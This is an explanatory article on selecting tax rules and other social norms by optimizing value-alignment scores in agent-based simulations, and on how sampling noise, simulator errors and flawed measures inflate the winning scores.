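# Overoptimizing norms against simulators and proxy measures of alignment

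## How norms are chosen by simulation, and how the choice can mislead

Some researchers choose rules for a society by testing many candidates in a computer simulation and keeping those that score best on a numerical measure of a value, such as equality. Taxation is a common subject. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) designed the taxes of a simulated economy. Its tax system had the best social outcome of the four compared, with more equality and little loss of productivity. One of the other three used the economist Emmanuel Saez's well-known method, which derives tax rates from how strongly people's earnings respond to taxation. *LLM Economist* (2025) presents a similar simulation as a place to optimize and audit fiscal policy before comparable algorithms are used in the real world.

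If a finance ministry adopted the winning tax schedule, the country might or might not become more equal. The schedule won among simulated workers, over a limited stretch of simulated time, on one formula for a good outcome. It may have won because it is a good tax, but also because the simulated runs happened to favor it, because the simulation was wrong about how people react to taxes, or because the formula left out something people care about.

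### Norms and agent-based models

In this line of research, a norm is a rule that a designer or an authority imposes on agents, though sociologists also use the word for customs that arise without anyone imposing them. Norms often contain adjustable numbers, such as a tax rate or a fine. A norm system is a set of norms with all their numbers fixed. For example, "tax income" and "fine evaders" become a norm system once the tax rate is set at 20% and the fine at half of what the evader owes.

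*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) distinguishes norms from values in computational terms. Conduct either complies with a norm or doesn't, whereas an outcome promotes a value to some degree. Checking compliance is therefore a constraint satisfaction problem, and promoting a value is an optimization problem. Choosing norms by simulation involves both, because the designer optimizes over rules that then constrain the agents. The paper also points out that existing norms may fail to promote the values behind them, which is a reason to search for better ones.

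The simulator in which the designer tries out candidate norms is usually an agent-based model, where many individual agents act and interact under stated rules. Each agent has its own wealth, job or location, and the program updates all of them step by step. The unemployment rate, for example, results from thousands of simulated hirings and dismissals rather than from an equation written for it. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes, such models have long been used to show how simple local rules lead to complex large-scale behaviour. They suit the design of norms because a tax, for instance, acts on individuals, while its effect on inequality depends on all of them together.

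### The search, step by step

In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) give the general procedure below and illustrate it with a toy model of taxation and tax evasion.

1. List the variables that completely describe the society at any moment, for example the wealth of every agent. A full set of their values is a state.
2. Write the norms, and fix the range within which each adjustable number may vary. All the permitted combinations together form the search space.
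3. Write a function that grades any state for the chosen value, from −1 (the state strongly opposes the value) through 0 (neutral) to +1 (the state strongly promotes it).
4. Take one candidate norm system and run the simulation under it many times, for a fixed number of steps. Chance makes the runs differ.
5. Grade the final state of each run and average the grades. This average is the candidate's alignment score.
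6. Do the same for other candidates, and keep the one with the highest score.

In symbols, the chosen norm system is

N* = arg max E[ f(s_end(N)) ],

where N ranges over the search space, s_end(N) is the state in which a run under N ends, f is the grading function and E is the expected value over everything that chance decides. "Arg max" means the N for which the expression is largest. The expectation is out of reach in practice, so the average over sampled runs stands in for it. If four runs under one tax schedule end in states graded 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5, its estimated score is 0.5.

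Trying every combination of parameter values would take too long, so designers use a search algorithm to choose which ones to test. Often this is an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of norm systems and generates new ones from the best. It needs only their scores, so it works even though no formula links a tax rate to the state of a simulated society ten steps later.

In a more realistic application, *An Evolutionary Approach to Find Optimal Policies with an Agent-Based Simulation* (De Bufala and Kant, 2019) used a model of the French labour market with 20,000 individuals and 3,000 firms, calibrated to 2014 statistics. The search varied ten numbers, including the minimum wage and the length of unemployment benefits, and graded outcomes on nine weighted criteria instead of a single value. Each candidate policy ran 16 times over eight simulated years. With 48 candidates per generation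 and about 380 generations, the search took around 14 days on a computing cluster. The winning policy banned fixed-term contracts and raised the minimum wage from €8.05 to €9.70 an hour. Simulated unemployment was 8.1% under this policy, compared with 9.9% under the existing rules. De Bufala and Kant present this as a proof of concept, and nobody has tested the policy in France itself.

### Where the score came from

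The idea of measuring how well a norm aligns with a value goes back to Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*. They treat a value as a preference between states of the world, expressed as a number from −1 to 1. A norm changes the results of actions. For example, under a 20% income tax, receiving a salary leads to a state with less money than it would without the tax. The norm's alignment is the average change in preference per step, taken over the paths the society can follow under the norm. They also define the relative alignment of two norms as one score minus the other, and pose the search for the best-scoring set of norms as an open question. Montes and Sierra took up that question, but graded only the final state. This often matters less than it seems to. If the preference between two states is just the difference between their grades, the changes along a path add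 up to the last state's grade minus the first's, so for paths of fixed length both definitions rank norms in the same order.

Scoring norms numerically lets a computer search for fairer rules and lets a designer compare rules that nobody has tried. Sierra and colleagues wanted a definition of alignment precise enough to engineer systems with. Barez and Torr (2023) adopted that definition in *Measuring Value Alignment*. They stress that it allows quantitative comparison of norms and makes trade-offs visible, such as the one between safety and efficiency in a self-driving car. They also grant that the formalism has not been empirically validated, so a precise score may not track what it is supposed to measure.

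### Three ways a winning score can mislead

A designer would like to maximize a norm's true value, meaning how well it would serve the intended value in the real society. Nobody can normally observe this in advance, so the designer instead optimizes a measurable proxy, the alignment score, which can differ from the true value in three ways.

Simulation can mislead when researchers test each candidate norm on too few random runs. The norm with the highest score is probably good, but it probably also got lucky, so its score will tend to drop a little when it is tested again. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) searched for written rules to govern six language-model agents gathering resources on a small grid. They scored each set of rules on productivity, survival and the absence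 of conflict, with a maximum score of 0.6. To save computing time, they ran each candidate only twice during the search. The winner scored 0.577 in the search but averaged 0.556 over ten runs. The drop was small because the winner's score varied little between runs, and it can be larger in noisier simulations. More runs reduce the error but take more computing time.

More runs do not correct a simulator that is wrong about people or the world. If a town forecasts its income from a doubled parking charge by assuming that the same drivers will keep coming, it may end up with an empty car park, however often it repeats the calculation. A behavioural misspecification is a difference between how simulated agents respond to a norm and how people would respond. Taxes are especially prone to this problem. *LLM Economist* points out that people's responsiveness to a tax itself shifts when the rates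 change, so the best rate changes too. The French labour model has a related weakness, because its calibration data come from a country with fixed-term contracts and the winning policy abolishes them. A simulator can also contain artifacts, which are features with no counterpart in the society, such as a fixed end date. If only the final state counts, a norm that produces a good last year at the expense of the year after is not penalised.

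Robotics engineers met this problem early. They often train a robot's controller in simulation, where falls do no damage, and then find that it does worse on the physical machine. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey used a small two-wheeled robot to test whether careful measurement and a proper treatment of noise could make simulations good enough for developing controllers. *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) describes the typical failure, in which robots evolved in simulation become finely tuned to the simulator even where it is wrong. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a 2025 survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, separates the difference between the simulated and real environments from the difference in a given controller's performance in each. A norm's sim-to-real gap is the second kind, the difference between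 its performance in simulation and in reality. The survey lists wrong assumptions about simulated human behaviour among the things a controller can exploit. In simulation's favour, it adds that successful transfer requires a controller that tolerates the differences between simulation and reality, rather than an exact replica of the world.

The remaining error lies in the measure. When a call centre rewards short calls, staff shorten some of them by hanging up. In robotics, *Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "objective gap" for a similar problem, where success in simulation is not real success. For example, a test may count a part as inserted because it reached the right depth, even though it would not have held.

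In an example from Sierra and colleagues, the winning norm depends on the formula used to measure equality. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each earns 6 if both do and 3 if neither does, while a lone defector earns 9 and the other player gets nothing. The candidate norms are no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a graduated tax that takes 5 from a gain of 9, 3 from a gain of 6 and nothing from smaller gains. One player always cooperates and the other chooses at random. If equality means a small relative gap between the players' total gains, the graduated tax wins. If it means a small gap so long as one's own gain does not fall, all three norms tie. The graduated tax comes last under the most selfish of the four formulas they tried, which rewards the cooperating player's own gain and hardly measures equality. Even when the graduated tax wins, the measure ignores that both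 players end up poorer, because the tax takes money from both and gives it to neither. Someone who values equality for the sake of the worse-off would not call that a success.

All three errors can affect a rule that someone wrote and tested once. Searching makes them worse, because a procedure that keeps the highest score favours candidates whose errors happen to raise their scores. Overoptimization means searching so hard on a proxy that the proxy keeps rising while the true value stalls or falls. Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimize it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked of monetary policy in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities use them for control.

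### An inflated score and a harmful rule

A norm system chosen by its simulated score can go wrong in two ways. Write S(N) for the score of a norm system N, T(N) for its true value on the same scale, N* for the chosen system, and N₀ for the rules already in force. The score is inflated if S(N*) > T(N*), meaning that the chosen system does less good than the score indicated. The change is harmful if T(N*) < T(N₀), meaning that the chosen system does less good than the rules it replaced. Neither condition implies the other.

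The rules that Kumar and colleagues found had a slightly inflated score, but at 0.556 they still did far better than human-written instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest, which scored 0.249. A ministry in that position would get worse results than it expected, but still better ones than with the human-written instructions.

The opposite case appears in Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*. Six language-model agents received 10 tokens a round and could pay any number into a common pool, which the game multiplied by 1.5 and shared out equally. A search found rules telling every agent to contribute all 10 tokens and to punish those who held back. The experimenters then lowered the multiplier and left the rules alone. At 0.75, every 10 tokens paid in come back as 7.5, so contributing destroys wealth. They scored each condition on the same scale:

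| Pool multiplier | No rules | Rules the agents voted for | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (used in the search) | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The score of the searched rules held steady throughout, but the rules went from the best of the three options to the worst because the alternatives improved when the incentives changed. A designer who checked only for inflation would have found nothing wrong. The comparison with having no rules was available because the world that changed was itself a simulation. Relative alignment, as Sierra and colleagues define it, makes the same comparison before adoption, but tests both norms in one simulator. This cancels errors that affect both norms equally, but not errors specific to the winner.

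## A published example: the tax rules that scored best for equality and fairness

Montes and Sierra illustrate their method with a toy model of taxation that is small enough to check by hand. They published the highest-scoring rules with all their numbers, so anyone can see what kind of society those rules produce. The model has no jobs, wages or prices. Agents own wealth, and at every step they pay part of it into a common fund and receive part of the fund back, although a few of them cheat.

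### The society and the search

The society has 200 agents, each starting with a random wealth between 0 and 100. Ten of them are evaders, who try to avoid the tax at every step. The other 190 always pay. At every step the program ranks the agents by wealth and divides them into fifths of 40 agents. Four norms then decide what happens to their money:

- Each fifth has its own tax rate, anywhere from 0% to 100% of an agent's current wealth.
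- Each fifth has its own share of the common fund, which its members split equally. The five shares add up to 100%.
- The authorities catch an evader with a certain probability. It cannot exceed 50%, because enforcement is difficult in reality too.
- A caught evader pays the tax it owed plus a further fraction, the fine, but never more than it owns.

The fund grows by 5% before it pays out, and evaders receive the same share as everyone else in their fifth.

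Montes and Sierra measure equality with the Gini index, a standard statistic of inequality. It is 0 when everyone owns the same and approaches 1 when one person owns everything:

G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄),

where the sum runs over all pairs of agents i and j (counting each pair in both orders), xᵢ is the wealth of agent i, n is the number of agents and x̄ is their average wealth. The equality score is 1 − 2G. The fairness score is 2p − 1, where p is the share of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth, so "fairness" here means that cheats become poor. For the two values together, Montes and Sierra multiply the scores, and put a minus sign in front when both are negative so that two failures do not count as a success.

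Each candidate's score is its average over 500 runs of ten steps, so luck has little effect on it. A genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary search, maintains 100 candidates. It picks each parent by drawing two candidates at random and taking the better one, blends the numbers of two parents into new candidates, and keeps the best five unchanged. It stops as soon as a candidate scores above 0.9. Otherwise, it stops after 500 generations, or after 50 without progress. A winning score of 0.95 therefore means that the rules passed the 0.9 threshold, but better ones may exist.

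Montes and Sierra ran separate searches for the tax rules with the highest equality score, the highest fairness score, and the highest product of the two. In a fourth search, they looked for the rules that made the lower of the two scores as high as possible. The table lists rates and shares from the poorest fifth to the richest.

| | No rules | Best for equality | Best for fairness | Best for the product | Best for the lower score |
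|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates (%) | 0 for all | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 |
| Shares of the fund (%) | 20 for all | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 |
| Chance of catching an evader | 0% | 44% | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Fine | 0% | 61% | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Equality score | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
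| Fairness score | −0.59 | −0.28 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Product score | −0.22 | −0.26 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

### Equality, with the evaders on top

The equality rules tax everyone at similar rates and pay out fairly similar shares. If every honest agent paid 27% and received the same payout, the gap between any two of them would shrink by 27% per step, leaving 4% after ten steps. So the honest agents end up with nearly the same wealth, and the Gini index falls from about 0.33 to 0.025.

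Most of the evaders, however, become the richest agents, because they keep their money whenever they are not caught and still collect their share of the fund. This hardly affects the equality score, because evaders make up only 5% of the population. In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, an earlier paper on the same model, Montes and Sierra (2021) concede that such rich evaders go against "our sense of what a fair tax code should produce", and that their fairness formula does not capture the problem. The formula only checks whether an evader is in the poorest fifth, so it treats an evader in the second-poorest fifth the same as one who is the richest agent.

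The fairness score of −0.28 means that 36% of the evaders finish in the poorest fifth. With no rules, about 20% would, because evaders start out spread evenly over the population. So by this formula the equality rules raise the society's fairness from −0.59 to −0.28, even though they put most of the evaders among the richest.

The product score can also rank the worse of two tax systems higher. The equality rules beat having no rules on both equality and fairness, yet their product score is lower, at −0.26 against −0.22. When fairness is negative, a gain in equality alone makes the product more negative, so a search that started among such rules could raise its score by making the society less equal. The rules with the highest product score do well on both values, so this flaw does not explain their success, but it could mislead a designer comparing two mediocre tax systems.

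### A fine of 61% for no particular reason

Montes and Sierra measure how much each norm contributes to a score with the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its players. If the four norms are switched on one at a time, starting with no rules, each changes the score by some amount. A norm's Shapley value is the average of that change over all 24 possible orders. For the equality rules, taxes contribute 0.50, catching evaders 0.07, redistribution 0.03 and the fine 0.01. These contributions add up to the whole rise in the score from 0.34 to 0.95.

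An average can understate the fine's effect in the complete rules, because a fine does nothing until someone catches evaders. But Montes and Sierra checked that switching on another norm never lowers the equality score in this case, and the fine comes last in a quarter of the orders. Removing it from the complete rules can therefore lower the score by at most about 0.04, four times its average effect of 0.01. Without any fine, the rules would still score about 0.91 and would still have ended the search.

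The figure of 61% is therefore close to arbitrary, though the difference between no fine and a 61% fine is large for anyone who has to pay it. A search tunes only the numbers that affect the score, but it returns the others with the same apparent precision, so a reader of the winning rules might assume that 61% was chosen for a good reason.

Taxes have a Shapley value of 0.00 in the rules that scored highest on the product, even though the rates reach 79%. Those rates are not arbitrary. Some norms in this case lower the score when added to others, so large positive and negative contributions can cancel out, leaving a value near zero.

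### Fairness, at the expense of the honest

The fairness rules catch evaders about as often as the equality rules do and fine them slightly less. They take 72% and 66% per step from the two richest fifths, where the undetected evaders are, and send 42% of the fund to the middle fifth, where most agents are honest. The poorest fifth pays 1% and gets 2% of the fund, so an evader who falls into it cannot get out. Redistribution has a Shapley value of 0.45, compared with 0.46 for catching evaders and 0.42 for the fine, so moving money away from the groups where evaders tend to be contributes about as much to the score as punishing them.

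These rules also impoverish many honest agents, most of whom end up in the lower half of the wealth range. The poorest fifth always has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 of its members are honest. Each of them receives one twenty-first of what a member of the middle fifth gets. The fairness formula includes nothing about honest agents, so their poverty doesn't lower the fairness score. The equality score still rises, from 0.34 to 0.60, because the rules narrow the whole distribution of wealth.

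The rules in the last column of the table have the highest fine, 85%, and a lower fairness score than the rules that scored highest on the product. They split the society into two classes, one with more than 50 units of wealth and one with less, and all the evaders are in the lower class. The equality score is still fairly high, at 0.74, because wealth varies little within each class and the classes are not very far apart, but people might not call a two-class society equal.

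A designer could also require a minimum score on each value instead of maximizing one. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* describes such thresholds as a form of satisficing, or accepting an option that is good enough. With a minimum of 0.7 on both values, the equality rules and the fairness rules would fail, and the rules in the last two columns would pass. These minimums protect only the values that the designer thought to measure, so protecting the honest poor would require a separate formula.

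### Taxing everyone at 100%

A more extreme set of rules shows how little it takes to score well on equality. Suppose that at each step the state takes everything from everyone and divides the fund equally, and that the authorities catch each evader half the time. The size of the fine makes no difference, because a caught evader loses everything anyway. Nobody has published this case, but its score is easy to estimate.

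After each step, every honest agent owns one share of the fund, and so does an evader whom the authorities have just caught. An evader who escaped once owns two shares, one who escaped twice in a row owns three, and so on. Half of the evaders own one share, a quarter own two and an eighth own three, which gives an average of two shares. But their average holding is worth only about 1.91 times the current share, because the fund grows and the older shares were smaller.

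Now take the current share as the unit of wealth. The honest agents do not differ from each other at all. There are 190 × 10 = 1,900 pairs of an honest agent and an evader, with an average gap of 0.91. The 45 pairs of evaders have an average gap of about 1.2. The average wealth in the society is 1.046. Counting each pair once removes the 2 from the denominator of the Gini index, so

G ≈ (1,900 × 0.91 + 45 × 1.2) / (200² × 1.046) ≈ 0.043,

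and the equality score is 1 − 2 × 0.043 ≈ 0.91.

That is just above the threshold of 0.9. If the search had found total confiscation first, it would have stopped and returned that rule. Confiscation scores slightly lower than the published equality rules because an evader gains much more by escaping a 100% tax than a 27% tax.

Average wealth in the simulation even rises, from 50 to about 80 in ten steps, because money grows only when it passes through the fund. In a real country, a tax of 100% would remove the reason to earn or save anything. The model doesn't include work, and a higher tax doesn't lead agents to hide their wealth or leave. The 190 honest agents pay in full whether the rate is 1% or 100%.

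The result depends heavily on this obedience. If 50% of the population evaded the 100% tax, instead of 5%, the same calculation gives an equality score of about 0.47. If everyone evaded it, the score would be about 0.35, hardly better than the 0.34 for no rules. People also respond to taxes by changing how much they work, and some other simulations include this.

### Measure, behaviour and artifact

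These faults have different causes and need different repairs. Rich evaders under the equality rules, poor honest agents under the fairness rules and the odd behaviour of the product are faults of the measure. They would remain even if the simulation predicted perfectly how people behave. A designer can repair them only by changing the formulas, for example by subtracting a penalty for each honest agent who becomes poorer.

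The simulated agents' willingness to pay a 100% tax is a behavioural misspecification. No formula for equality can correct it, because the simulated society's Gini index really is low. The agents have to respond to the rules. Earlier research on designing norms took this more seriously. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) looked for norms that rational agents would choose to follow. In their method, successful norms spread through the population and unsuccessful ones die out, so a rule that agents do better by breaking should not survive. They tested it in simulated traffic, where drivers have their own reason to obey because they want to avoid collisions. Total confiscation would probably fail this kind of test, since every agent in the tax model gains by evading it.

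The fund's growth is an artifact of the simulation. Real governments do invest some of their revenue, but private wealth grows too. In the model, a society without taxes stays exactly as it was at the start, so comparing taxes with having no rules makes every tax look better than it should.

The fixed length of ten steps is another artifact that directly affects the tax rates. A rate of 27% leaves 4% of the original gap between two honest agents after ten steps. With twenty steps, a rate of 15% would do the same. The published rates thus depend partly on how fast wealth has to be equalized before the simulation ends, a deadline that no real society faces. And since only the final state counts, a society that was equal all along gets the same score as one that became equal at the last moment. Montes and Sierra mention the alternative of scoring every state and taking the average or the minimum.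 This would reward early equality, but the simulation would still have a fixed end.

### What the model was for

Montes and Sierra say that their example bears only a remote resemblance to real tax codes and isn't meant to reflect tax policy reliably, so it would be unfair to judge it as a proposal for one. They left out the agents' reasoning to keep the example simple and concentrate on the search for norms, but the method also works with agents who decide for themselves whether to obey. They expect the best norms to depend on how the agents reason and on how many reason in each way, which implies that the winning rates are specific to this simulated society.

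They also designed the Shapley values and the table of cross-scores to guard against bad winners. The designer is supposed to inspect the rules with these tools, revise the formulas or the norms if something looks wrong, and search again. The tools do help in their own example, where the cross-scores show that the equality rules are lenient towards evaders and the Shapley values show that the fine barely matters.

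But both tools use the same simulator and the same formulas as the search. Under the 100% tax, if the program breaks ties at random, only about a tenth of the evaders would be in the poorest fifth, giving a fairness score of about −0.8. A designer would notice that score and reject the rules as too lenient on evaders, but would see nothing in the output about any other drawbacks of taking everyone's wealth. Montes and Sierra hope that later work will apply the method to real policy design. A designer doing that would also need evidence from outside the simulator.

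### How later papers test their winners

In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) used the same tax model to search for rules that serve several values at once. Their system, NOVA, first finds a set of compromises in which no value can improve unless another gets worse. The simulated citizens then vote for one of them. After the search, Riad and colleagues sampled 5,000 further runs. This guards against picking rules that scored well by luck, but the new runs use the same kind of society, with obedient taxpayers, a growing fund and ten steps.

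They report rules that score 0.86 on equality and 0.80 on fairness, which they consider better than the rules in the 2021 paper by Montes and Sierra, which served one value at a time. But the printed rules are hard to make sense of. They catch 92% of evaders, although the stated limit is 50%. The five shares of the fund add up to 276% instead of 100%, so taken literally, the fund would pay out almost three times what it holds. The numbers may be on a different scale that the paper does not explain. Without that explanation, nobody could adopt these rules or check them by hand.

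Another experiment included values held by particular groups. For example, the richest fifth wanted as much of the total wealth as possible, and the poorest fifth wanted a low tax rate. The rules that won the vote taxed the poorest fifth at 71% and the richest fifth at 37%, but also gave the poorest the largest share of the fund. The score for the poorest group's value, 0.29, reflects only the tax rate, so it is a poor measure of whether the poorest gained or lost overall.

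An earlier version of the work, by Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2022) under the same title, reports a best equality score of 0.99999582, which is almost perfect equality. Its fairness scores are a clearer warning sign, because they go up to 7 on a measure that cannot exceed 1 as Montes and Sierra defined it. Either the program computed a different measure or it contained an error. A search can exploit such an error like any other flaw. The fairness scores in the 2023 version are within the possible range.

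More recent papers have moved from tax rates to written rules for language-model agents, but they test them in similar ways. Kumar and colleagues tested their winning rules in the same small grid world where they had found them, and two of the ten runs behind the final average came from the search itself. They also varied the weights for productivity, survival and conflict, and the evolved rules ranked above the instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest under all 27 combinations. That ranking was guaranteed under any weights that reward productivity, because the evolved rules had far higher productivity and the same survival and conflict. Kumar and colleagues leave the question of whether evolved rules transfer to other environments to future work.

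Niranjani and colleagues go furthest in testing their rules, because they lower the common pool's multiplier after the search. But they ran this test in a modified version of the original game, and they make no claims about real deployment. None of these papers on tax rules or language-model agents tested its winning rules on people or in a simulator that someone else had built.

The searched rules kept a steady score in the changed game because of a weakness in the measure. The productivity part of the score divides the agents' average wealth by what they would own if everyone always contributed everything, and that amount falls with the pool's multiplier. Agents who contribute all their tokens therefore get the same productivity score whether the pool creates wealth or destroys it.

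## What theory says about picking the highest score

Suppose that a search returns a norm system with an alignment score of 0.95, although its true value in the real society would be only 0.45. Sampling noise, errors in the simulator and errors in the measure each account for part of the gap. With S(N) for the score of a norm system N and T(N) for its true value, as before,

S(N) − T(N) = [S(N) − S∞(N)] + [S∞(N) − R(N)] + [R(N) − T(N)].

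Here S∞(N) is the score the simulator would give N after infinitely many runs, and R(N) is the score the designer would get by applying the same formula to the real society under N. The brackets are, in order, the sampling noise, the simulator error and the measurement error. If S∞(N) is 0.93 and R(N) is 0.60, the brackets equal 0.02, 0.33 and 0.15. Errors with opposite signs can cancel out, so a small total gap does not prove that each part is small.

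A designer can estimate the noise by rerunning the simulation. To estimate the simulator error, they need to observe real people living under the norm, and to estimate the measurement error, they need to judge what the formula leaves out. Even without such evidence, some mathematics shows how each error behaves when someone picks the highest of many scores.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the curse its name and showed that it arises even if no single estimate is biased. Suppose that candidate i has the exact simulator score μᵢ and the estimated score vᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, where the noise εᵢ is zero on average. Let k be the candidate with the highest estimate and m the one with the highest exact score. Then v_k ≥ v_m and μ_k ≤ μ_m, so

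v_k − μ_k ≥ v_m − μ_m.

The right side averages zero because m is chosen by its exact score, not its noise. The left side is the winner's overestimate, so the overestimate averages at least zero, and more than zero if there is any chance of picking the wrong candidate.

The overestimate also has a ceiling. The winner's noise cannot be larger than the largest noise among all the candidates, so

E[v_k − μ_k] ≤ E[max εᵢ].

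The two sides are equal when all candidates are equally good, because the candidate with the largest noise then has the highest score. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the right side is s times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. This expected maximum is 0.85 for 3 draws, 2.04 for 30, 3.24 for 1,000 and about 4.25 for 50,000.

The search for tax rules tested up to 50,000 candidates (100 in each of at most 500 generations), with 500 runs each. A score between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 1, which it reaches only if half the runs end at each extreme. The standard error of an average over 500 runs is therefore at most 1/√500, or 0.045, and the winner's expected inflation is at most 4.25 × 0.045 ≈ 0.19. If single runs have a more plausible standard deviation of 0.2, the inflation is at most about 0.04. Luck therefore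 cannot explain why the best rules for equality scored 0.61 higher than no rules.

This calculation rests on several assumptions:

- All candidates are equally good. This is the worst case, and real candidates differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The expected disappointment falls from 0.85 standard deviations when the values are equal to 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart. Their original paper had put the middle figure at 0.22, so the curse fades more slowly than they first thought.
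- The noise is normal, and independent between candidates. A cruder bound, √(2 ln n)/√500, needs neither condition and gives 0.21 instead of 0.19.
- Every candidate gets its own random runs. If all candidates face the same 500 random starting populations, the comparison between them is fairer, but the search can gradually tailor the rules to those populations, and the bound no longer holds.

The number of runs per candidate matters much more than the number of candidates. Testing 5 million candidates instead of 50,000 would raise the expected maximum only from about 4.25 to 5.2, while cutting the runs from 500 to 5 would make the inflation ten times as large. With two runs, as in the search by Kumar and colleagues, the standard error is about 16 times what it would be with 500.

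### Removing the luck from a score

Many evolutionary searches, including Montes and Sierra's, carry their best candidates over unchanged. If the program also keeps the old scores, a candidate that scored high by luck keeps its advantage. Suppose rule A has an exact score of 0.80 but a measured score of 0.88, while rule B has an exact score of 0.84 and a measured score of 0.85. Rule A stays ahead of rule B and remains a parent for new candidates, generation after generation. A stopping threshold also favours lucky scores, because a search that ends as soon as any score passes 0.9 may end on a rule whose exact score is 0.88.

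The simplest fix is to run the winner again and report only the new average. The new runs played no part in the choice, so their noise is as likely to lower the average as to raise it, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) contains a short proof that the resulting estimate is unbiased. Averaging old and new runs together removes only part of the bias. Kumar and colleagues' final average of 0.556, for example, included the two search runs, and the eight new runs alone must have averaged about 0.55. The fix also works only once, because a designer who dislikes the new average, goes back to the search and tests another winner on the same runs has made those runs part of the selection.

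Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what was plausible beforehand. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If the exact scores of candidates are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ, and an estimate v has standard error s, the corrected estimate is

m + (v − m) × τ² / (τ² + s²).

Suppose m is 0.60, τ is 0.10 and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.2. Rule A scored 0.90 over 4 runs, so its standard error is 0.10. The correction halves its lead over m, which gives a corrected score of 0.75. Rule B scored 0.86 over 100 runs, so its standard error is 0.02 and its corrected score is 0.85. After the correction, B is the better choice, although A had the higher average.

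Shrinkage removes the bias only if the assumed distribution of exact scores is right, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also points out. This is a problem in an evolutionary search, where candidates improve from one generation to the next. A distribution fitted to the first generation would shrink the scores of good later rules too much.

The same problem arises when companies run A/B tests, which are randomized comparisons between versions of a product. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) propose a form of shrinkage for it in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared several corrections in *Valuing Winners* and found none that is always best. The uncorrected estimate did best when the options differed a lot. When they were similar, the best method was cross-fitting, which means choosing with one part of the data and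 estimating with another. The last generations of an evolutionary search mostly contain near-copies of each other, so separate data for the final estimate is the natural choice there. A simulator can produce as many new runs for this as the designer has time for.

### Errors that repeat in every run

More runs bring the score closer to S∞(N), but S∞(N) is itself inaccurate if the simulator is. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the simulator overrates a norm by 0.1, the typical error of an average over 500 runs is √(0.1² + 0.2²/500) ≈ 0.1004. Averaging over 50,000 runs only reduces it to 0.1000.

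A search favours norms that score too high because of errors in the simulator, just as it favours norms that score high by chance. But the simulator's errors repeat in every run, so the winning norm will still score well when a designer retests it with fresh runs in the same simulator. The same happens when analysts estimate a model from data, use it to choose a rule, and then evaluate that rule with the same model. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) also describe this as a winner's curse.

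In the 1970s, the economist Robert Lucas gave a reason to expect large errors for new rules in particular. A model fitted to past data describes how people behaved under the old rules, and people may behave differently once the rules change. Economists call this the Lucas critique. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) mentions it as a close relative of Goodhart's law.

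Suppose that under a 20% income tax people hide 5% of all income, and that each further percentage point of tax leads them to hide one more percentage point. At a tax rate t above 20%, revenue as a share of all income is then t × (1.15 − t). A simulator in which people always hide 5% of income predicts 0.95t. At 20% both give 0.19, so the simulator matches the existing data. A search for the highest revenue in this simulator would choose a rate of 100% and predict revenue of 0.95. Actual revenue would be 0.15, less than the 0.19 raised at 20%. The rate that maximizes actual revenue is 57.5%, which raises 0.33.

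One wrong number in a simulator's model of behaviour can ruin the result of a search, even if the simulator ranks most candidates fairly well. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user for 100 rounds. The user likes content close to their current taste, which drifts towards whatever they have already seen. The candidate algorithms differed only in how quickly they adjusted to the user's feedback. In the measure used to choose between them, the user's original taste counted as much as 50 past items. In the "true" version it counted as much as only 5, so recommendations changed the user's taste much more.

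Measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidates. The candidate with the highest measured satisfaction scored 61,099, but its true satisfaction was only 986, while the best candidate's was 56,539. The satisfaction formula exaggerates the damage, because content that misses the user's taste by 0.01 scores less than a tenth as much as an exact match. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present the example as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that the candidate with the highest measured score can be terrible even when the measure correlates highly with the truth across all candidates.

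### Why the largest error matters

If the designer knows that no score is wrong by more than some number e, the choice cannot be too bad. Let N* be the norm system with the highest score and N° the one with the highest true value. Then

T(N*) ≥ S(N*) − e ≥ S(N°) − e ≥ T(N°) − 2e.

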